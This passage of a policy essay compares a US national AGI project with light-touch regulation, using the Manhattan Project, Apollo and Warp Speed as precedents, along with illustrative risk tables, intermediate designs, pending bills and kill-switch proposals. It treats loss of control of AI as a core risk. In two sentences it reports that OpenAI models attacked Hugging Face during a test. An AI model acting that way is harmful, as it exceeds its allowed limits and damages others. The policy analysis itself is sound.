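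Codebreaking is a better precedent for supporters of secrecy. Thousands of people at Bletchley Park in England read Germany's coded messages during the war. The Germans never worked out that Britain had broken their main cipher, and the public learned of it only in 1974. Yet one member of staff, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union, so even this project failed to keep its secret from a future rival.

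More than 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went to building factories and producing uranium and plutonium, so a country whose spies obtained perfect drawings still needed years to build a bomb. Someone who steals AI training methods must likewise still train a model, but someone who steals model weights already has a trained one. A stolen AI capability could therefore spread faster than the bomb's history suggests.

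The Manhattan Project had no real equivalent to a company publishing its weights or selling access to millions of customers, a difference that Gibbons stresses. The Smyth Report outlined how to make a bomb, whereas an open-weight release gives people the finished product. So the history supports the claim that secrecy can delay a rival, but not that it can preserve a monopoly for long. It doesn't support the light-touch regime either, since that regime leaves companies free to publish the equivalent of the secrets that Soviet spies had to steal.

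### Whether being first brought stability

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. Its leaders expected this to give them great influence. But by late 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes had found that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviets, and he then accepted a more cooperative approach. In March 1946, a government committee proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous atomic work, including the American bombs. Three months later, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations.

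Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would first have had to allow a survey of its uranium and other atomic resources. The United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage and could have left before then, after learning Soviet secrets and giving up little. No country could have used its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with every country destroying its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed the plan. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the talks continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the International Atomic Energy Agency that followed in 1957 was much weaker.

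Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better American offer would have succeeded. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb in August 1945 and didn't want foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which sites to attack. The Baruch Plan's failure therefore doesn't show that a more generous offer would have prevented the arms race.

The comparison weakens one hope behind the national project, that a country with a comfortable lead will use it to negotiate. Baruch's team expected American dominance to last for decades, so they preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions. A project director with a two-year lead might reason the same way. If the lead turned out to be much shorter, the best time to negotiate would already have passed.

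The monopoly also led several American generals and well-known writers to argue, between 1945 and 1949, for attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it had a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, called for threatening war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back because the public was tired of war, many officials found the idea un-American, the Soviet army could have overrun Europe in response, and officials thought they had plenty of time. Good information about the Soviet programme might have removed that last reason for restraint. This complicates Belfield's advice, because better intelligence can calm a race based on a mistake about a rival, but it can also show a government that its time is running out.

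After the Soviet test, both countries built hydrogen bombs. Their combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. AI Frontiers points out that this arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

Someone who thinks the bomb kept the peace can reply that the great powers have not fought another world war. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, thinks the bomb plausibly reduced this risk by making direct war between nuclear powers close to suicidal. But that kind of peace requires at least two nuclear powers, so it is a poor argument for being the only one. A defender of the Manhattan Project could also say that the alternative would have been worse. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*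 suggests that without the project the bomb would have come a few years later, and probably to several countries at about the same time. Nobody knows whether that would have been more dangerous than an American monopoly followed by a Soviet bomb.

The history of biological weapons counts against the opposite view, that restraint brings stability. It suggests that restraint may achieve very little if a rival can't verify it. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating too.

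Supporters of an AI project can also argue that superintelligence would give its owner a more lasting advantage. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little once a country can strike back after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops mattering. The first AI power might keep improving its systems and stay ahead. If so, the four-year nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to how long an American lead would last. But this argument undermines the usual appeal to the Manhattan Project, because it relies on an advantage that the bomb never gave.

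### What a wartime bomb project did not have to deal with

Some differences affect whether the United States could repeat the Manhattan Project. Tooze (2026) considers political economy the most important of these in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic translation of his Financial Times column of October 2026. The bomb came from a state programme that helped to start the era of large, publicly funded science. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, funded first by technology companies and increasingly by Wall Street. Its leading figures are therefore business people with huge conflicts of interest, and when they warn of extinction, people suspect them of wanting rules that protect their own companies.

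Companies also took part in the Manhattan Project, but on very different terms. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned everything it made there. AI companies already own their models, and their investors don't need the government to get started. The backers of Stargate, a private data centre venture, have promised $100 billion to $500 billion, at least three times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A government that wanted control would have to take over or outbid a working industry, and its money would do much less to persuade companies to help than it did in wartime.

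Commercial demand creates another problem. No business depended on atomic bombs in 1942, so keeping them secret cost the economy almost nothing. Critics such as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI has uses throughout the economy. If the reference project withheld the best models, hospitals, programmers and banks would lose tools they could otherwise buy. This would put steady pressure on officials to release more, a pressure Groves never faced.

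The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, since the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. An AGI project has no agreed end point, because experts disagree about what counts as AGI and systems may surpass people in some fields long before others. The director could therefore always say that the decisive stage was still ahead and that the emergency powers had to continue.

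Even the atomic bomb was less of an endpoint than it seemed. Tooze notes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. The threat to civilisation came in the 1950s with the hydrogen bomb. The institutions that the United States had created to win the first race were ready for the next, more dangerous one. A national AI project with a modest first goal could develop in the same way.

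Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because she thinks control of both nuclear weapons and AI gives single individuals too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the heads of AI companies can release models that may eventually harm millions of people. The concern applies to a national project as well as to light-touch regulation, because the project could give the president both powers.

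### Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

People who want a large government effort without the secrecy of Los Alamos often prefer other precedents. Coral's *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* recommends the scientific collaboration that sequenced human DNA as a model. The national project is closer to two American programmes: Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed, which helped companies develop COVID-19 vaccines.

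| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1942 | 1961 | 2020 |
| Proof of success | A test explosion | A landing on live television | Large clinical trials |
| Who owned the result | The government | The government | The companies |
| Openness | Secret | Mostly public | Mostly public |
| Who could refuse on safety grounds | The project's own leaders | NASA's own managers | An outside regulator |
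| Danger if others copied it | Very high | Low | None; wide use was the aim |

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that the Apollo programme is a better model for AI than the Manhattan Project. Each took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, but Apollo was civilian and open, and it inspired people to study science. They want an AI programme that helps schools and small businesses use AI, pays for safety research and new technical approaches, builds power plants, and talks to China. They think a secret military project would make the public distrust AI and provoke the race it was meant to win.

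Apollo also provides better evidence on safety than its supporters usually mention. In January 1967, a capsule fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA launched no crew for about 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, even though it was racing the Soviet Union and had a presidential deadline. It still reached the Moon in July 1969. So a government project can pause during a race, at least after a visible disaster and when its schedule can absorb the delay.

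The Apollo model leaves out the dangers that success could create. A working Moon rocket wasn't at risk of escaping its makers' control, and a terrorist group that obtained the drawings could have done nothing with them. NASA could show its work to the world because little of it was dangerous to copy. Chessen and Martell do want the government to help protect expensive AI models from theft, but that part of their programme would resemble Los Alamos more than Apollo.

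Apollo is also an odd precedent for spreading technology through society, the part of the plan they stress most. A 2010 article in the journal Research Policy, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each served a single government customer. Neither needed millions of people and firms to adopt its technology, as a programme to get AI into every small business would.

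Operation Warp Speed is a closer match for today's AI industry because it left private companies in charge of their own products. In "We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI" (*Washington Examiner*, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposed copying it to build an AI researcher that achieves ten years of progress in one. The government would define the goal, set benchmarks, coordinate computing power, fund some risky research and protect the companies from spies. Laye was certain that the right coordination could produce such a researcher within a year.

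The vaccine programme supported several competitors, which was sensible because each vaccine had to pass trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before the public received it, and a failed candidate harmed few people. With AI, the race itself may be the danger, and a model can cause damage during testing, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Speeding up several developers at once would leave less time for safety work unless something else slowed them down.

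In the vaccine programme, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held the companies back. In October 2020 it told them to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the final dose before asking for emergency approval, so no vaccine could be ready before the presidential election. The White House had resisted this rule. Laye wants the government to set tests for AI, but he doesn't propose a regulator that could refuse a model that failed the tests or passed them too quickly. The FDA also knew what a vaccine trial should measure, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether people can control an AI researcher that works ten times as fast as they do.

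## Combining the estimates and considering options in between

To reach a verdict, we need to estimate each risk under each option and set out the numbers so that a critic can change one and see how the verdict changes. The table shows illustrative percentages that two imaginary analysts might give for the reference cases. Both analysts count each bad future only under the catastrophe that comes first. This makes the four catastrophes mutually exclusive, so the analysts can add up their probabilities.

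| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A, national project | 15 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| Analyst A, light-touch | 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 38 |
| Analyst B, national project | 10 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 36 |
| Analyst B, light-touch | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 24 |

A prefers the project by 8 points and B prefers light-touch regulation by 12. Both agree, as in Barnett and Scher's grades, that the project is safer on misuse and more dangerous on war and lock-in. They disagree about how large these differences are and whether the project also reduces loss of control.

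### Finding the number that changes the answer

Without lock-in, A's total for the project is 24, which is 14 below the total for light-touch regulation. A's ranking therefore reverses if the chance of lock-in under the project exceeds 14%. To defend the ranking, A has to show only that the true figure is very unlikely to be above 14%, not that 6% is right. If A would accept any figure from 3% to 20%, A doesn't have a firm verdict.

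The break-even assumes that A's other numbers stay the same. If A adopted B's estimates for lock-in, 15% and 5%, the project would still be safer, at 39 to light-touch regulation's 40. The gap in lock-in between the options would have to exceed 11 points to change A's mind, and B's gap is 10. If A also adopted B's estimates for war, light-touch regulation would be safer, at 40 to the project's 41.

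B would choose light-touch regulation even if lock-in didn't count, because B thinks the project adds more risk of war than it removes from misuse. Without lock-in, B's total risk is 19 under light-touch regulation and 21 under the project. A supporter of the project would therefore need to offer B more than better protection against coups.

The two verdicts are 20 points apart. Lock-in accounts for 7 of those points, misuse for 6, loss of control for 5 and war for 2, so no single discovery is likely to make A and B agree.

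The totals also give all catastrophes equal weight, but someone might consider a permanent dictatorship worse than a war from which the world could recover. They would have to count such lock-in as almost four times as bad as the other catastrophes to prefer light-touch regulation.

### Three ways to get the comparison wrong

The two options should be compared under equally competent governments. Forethought points out that good versions of both probably go together, because both depend on the US government doing its job well. Suppose that under a competent government the total risk is 15% with a project and 18% with regulated companies, while under an incompetent one it is 45% and 40%. Centralising then removes 3 points of risk under the competent government and adds 5 under the incompetent one. It is easy to compare the competent project with the badly regulated companies instead, which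 makes centralising seem to remove 25 points. Critics of the project make the reverse mistake when they compare a corrupt project with companies that keep all their promises.

Another error is to count the same risk more than once. Suppose China steals a model and catches up, the project's director drops precautions to stay ahead, and the next system escapes. An analyst who adds separate entries for theft, an arms race and loss of control has counted this one scenario three times. Theft and racing are causes of the four catastrophes, so they should change the numbers in the table but not have their own columns.

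Another mistake is to compare the options at the same date instead of at the same level of capability. If the project reached superintelligence at the end of 2029 and the companies a year later, a comparison at the end of 2030 would include the project's most dangerous year and leave out the companies'. The slower option does allow more time for preparations outside the laboratories, such as building vaccine factories and negotiating treaties. An analyst can account for the extra year by lowering that option's risk of misuse or war.

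### Two published verdicts

Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would probably be harmful, because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefits to be modest, because China would react and because the government could secure several developers and limit racing between them. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and admit they haven't modelled how the risks trade off. Someone who shares A's view of loss of control could accept much of their reasoning and still want a project.

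Hadshar and Davidson list several discoveries that could prove them wrong. It might be impossible to secure more than one developer, or China might lack the compute to respond. Somebody might design a project that reliably shared its models and resisted a coup. Regulation might also fail to restrain competing companies. In 2024 they thought such regulation was quite feasible, but two years later Congress hasn't passed any.

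In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh ranks the options differently. He thinks by far the best plan is for the United States and China to agree to slow down. His second choice is an effort led by the US government to build a lead of at least a year and use it for automated safety research. He ranks company-led development below both, because he thinks that without government oversight at least one company would very probably rush into building a superintelligence it couldn't control. He also doubts that the risk of war is much lower when companies lead.

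Part of this disagreement comes from assuming different alternatives to a project. Hadshar and Davidson compare centralisation with companies under decent regulation, while Marsh compares government leadership with companies under very little regulation. His government-led plan is also more aggressive than the reference project, since it includes sabotaging Chinese developers that won't cooperate.

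### Can light-touch regulation last?

Barnett and Scher call light-touch regulation untenable because they have seen no credible account of how it could stay stable. They expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. They wrote this in May 2025, so events over the following year and a half are a first test.

At first, federal policy went the other way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an action plan of July 2025, an executive order of December 2025 and legislative recommendations of March 2026, all meant to remove rules the administration considered burdensome. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the government would examine the most advanced models if their developers agreed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it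 began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a broad launch in July, making government approval of new models a practice.

There is also evidence against the claim. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. The White House Accord that followed was voluntary, while the binding rules have come from states such as California and New York.

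Barnett and Scher were right that Washington wouldn't stay out, but officials have intervened in the release of models without taking over their training or ownership. Informal requests might satisfy officials for years, because they give officials influence without a new law or budget. The requests also follow no published standard and carry no right of appeal, so a company can't easily tell whether officials are delaying its model because it is dangerous or because they dislike the company.

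Government involvement doesn't have to lead to a single project either. Forethought disputes the common argument that rising costs will leave only one developer. It argues that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get what it needs through contracts.

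If light-touch regulation can't last, its risk depends partly on what replaces it. Suppose there is an even chance that a crisis turns it into a hurried national project with a total risk of 45%. B's figure for light-touch regulation then rises from 24% to 34.5%, almost as high as the 36% for a planned project. B would still choose light-touch regulation, but would have good reason to prepare a better replacement than a hurried project.

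### Three designs in between

Other designs combine features of the two reference cases. The table gives the likely direction of each risk for three such designs.

| Design | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed companies with state-provided security | Lower than light-touch, if the regulator can stop training | Lower than light-touch | Close to light-touch | Slightly higher than light-touch |
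| US-led allied partnership | Close to the project | Close to the project | Unclear | Lower than the project |
| One trainer, many sellers | Close to the project | Slightly higher than the project | Close to the project | Lower than the project, if sellers get strong models |

#### Licensed companies

In this design, several companies keep developing frontier models, but they need permission for the largest training runs, and the government helps guard their weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a country could adopt such a system gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a large run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as rocket companies already do before a launch. A company that refused to comply would not get the chips.

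The regulator also has to find runs that nobody reported. One method is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be in use for a secret training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, so the company's work stays private. Belfield's scheme assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. If better methods let a small data centre train a dangerous model, the licence wouldn't cover it.

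For A, licensing would have to remove more than 8 of light-touch regulation's 38 points to beat the project. If state security halved misuse, that would remove 6 points, and the regulator would have to remove the rest, mainly by reducing loss of control. B already prefers several companies, so B should accept licensing if it prevents more harm than it causes. The main new danger is that officials could withhold a licence to punish a company, as the Pentagon did with its contracts in the Anthropic dispute. Published criteria and a right to go to court would make that harder.

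#### An allied partnership

Belfield also proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would start with a pilot and grow only if the pilot went well, and other frontier projects would join later. He argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less threatening than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* works out a similar idea in detail. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and other countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would ban large training runs outside the project without the project's approval, and hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

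The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. An American president would therefore have to persuade at least five other founding governments before deploying a new system.

Technical measures would support these rules. Half of the project's compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding country only part of them, so that no government could run the model alone. These measures protect against a coup better than a board whose members the president can dismiss. But each government with a kill switch gives saboteurs another target, and a member could threaten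 to shut the project down over an unrelated dispute.

The plan could raise or lower the risk of war. It offers a share of the profits and access to some models to countries that don't race, and China could join as a non-founding member. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. Beijing might see these terms as a fair deal or as an ultimatum from a hostile alliance.

Forethought tentatively considered such a project feasible and desirable. It worried that decisions might be slow and that power might be more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. In a later update to the note, its author reports being more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

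#### One trainer and many sellers

Forethought suggests limiting a central project's power by having it do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive phase of training. The project would then pass models nearly as good as its best to several companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law would forbid the project to sell anything itself, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices.

The difficulty is how to give the companies access to the models. If each company receives the weights, thieves again have several targets. If the project keeps the weights and lets the companies use the models over a network, the director can cut any of them off. Each arrangement therefore makes either misuse or lock-in less likely but the other more likely.

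The law would also have to cover later training, because companies can make a model much more capable after the first phase and might race each other to do so. The project would want to use its own models for AI research. It could then build far better systems for itself while sharing only older ones, so an outside body would have to measure the gap between them.

### What the bills before Congress could block

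Three bills would move the United States towards licensed companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | What the government could block | Important limit |
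|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican | Release of dangerous models, growth in capabilities above a set rate, and fully automated AI research | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Release of any advanced model without approval | Approval comes after training |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | No binding federal safety standards |

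The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address loss of control. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would not take effect until September 2028.

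The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, would in effect turn the administration's informal approvals into a formal licence and give companies a clearer procedure. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a release licence would have come too late to prevent the attack.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can apply to a model at that earlier stage, but only if someone recognises the danger in time. Under the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days and a final one for 90, and could renew the final order only with new findings. An order required a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Developers could challenge an order in court, and breaking one could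 cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

The July version also made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would reduce the danger of officials using a vague emergency to take control of a company, though they might still use the Defense Production Act on national defence grounds.

The bills expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. Democrats will control the next Congress, where sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but President Trump can still veto them.

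### Choosing when to decide

The United States doesn't have to choose a permanent arrangement now. Waiting has value because centralisation is hard to reverse. Once the companies' teams have merged and their best staff have moved to a government site, nobody can quickly recreate five independent competitors. But waiting for certainty is also dangerous. If a merger takes a year and the warning comes six months before a dangerous capability, the project will start too late to help.

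Some preparations help under either option. Marsh recommends a small joint committee of Congress, with its own expert staff and the power to demand documents, to study AGI for two years. He also wants a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. A licensing agency could use the registry to find secret training runs, a national project could use it to plan, and negotiators could use it to check compliance with an agreement with China.

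His other main technical proposal is equipment that limits a data centre to running approved models and prevents it from training new ones. A government could then pause training without switching off the services that businesses depend on. This work would take too long to begin in a crisis, because engineers would first have to design the equipment and test it in small data centres, and the government would need a few thousand vetted installers and auditors.

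In July, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). This ability is useful whether a chief executive, a regulator or a project director gives the order. Forethought also suggests research on security and on detecting secret loyalties.

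Other preparations are less neutral. A law that let the government take over the companies' compute in an emergency would make a later merger faster, but China might see it as the first step of that merger. Marsh considers such measures risky because they could make racing more attractive to the United States and frighten China. He is even unsure about making data centres secure enough to keep out a foreign state, which others see as an obvious improvement.

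#### Signs that would justify centralising

A frightening demonstration of the kind Aschenbrenner expects isn't enough. It would show that the danger had grown, but not that one project would handle it better than five licensed companies. The useful signs are failures that a single project could plausibly fix:

- Foreign spies steal weights from companies that already have government-provided security, and investigators find that the number of sites was the problem.
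- A developer defies a legal order to stop, or the regulator repeatedly discovers large training runs that it should have known about.
- One company automates its research and leaves its competitors so far behind that they can no longer check its power, even after the government orders it to share its models.
- China offers to accept inspections, but only if the United States puts its most advanced training at a few sites under government control.

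Each sign should change an estimate in the table. For example, B would need to add more than 12 points to the risk of light-touch regulation before choosing the project. A theft from a company without government security should add few points, because the country could still try providing that security.

#### Signs that a project should stop

A project needs stopping rules before it begins, since the Manhattan Project continued after its German rival had dropped out. One sign that it should stop would be the president dismissing the safety board for refusing a training run. That should raise A's estimate of the chance of lock-in well above 6%, perhaps past the break-even of 14%. Another sign would be a shorter lead over China than before the project started. Good evidence that China wasn't racing, or a verified agreement to halt, would remove much of the remaining case for the project.

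Congress could let the project's legal authority expire after two years, so that the project would stop by default. Supporters would have to win a vote to continue it, and members could first demand current estimates of all four risks. This would work only if the project couldn't pay for itself and Congress was willing to let it end.

The law should also specify what happens to the models when the project closes. If the project gave its best weights to the five companies, it would create five targets for thieves and restart the race from a more dangerous point. It would be safer to split the encrypted weights among several institutions, so that none of them could run the model alone. The staff could then return to companies that would need a licence for their next large training run.
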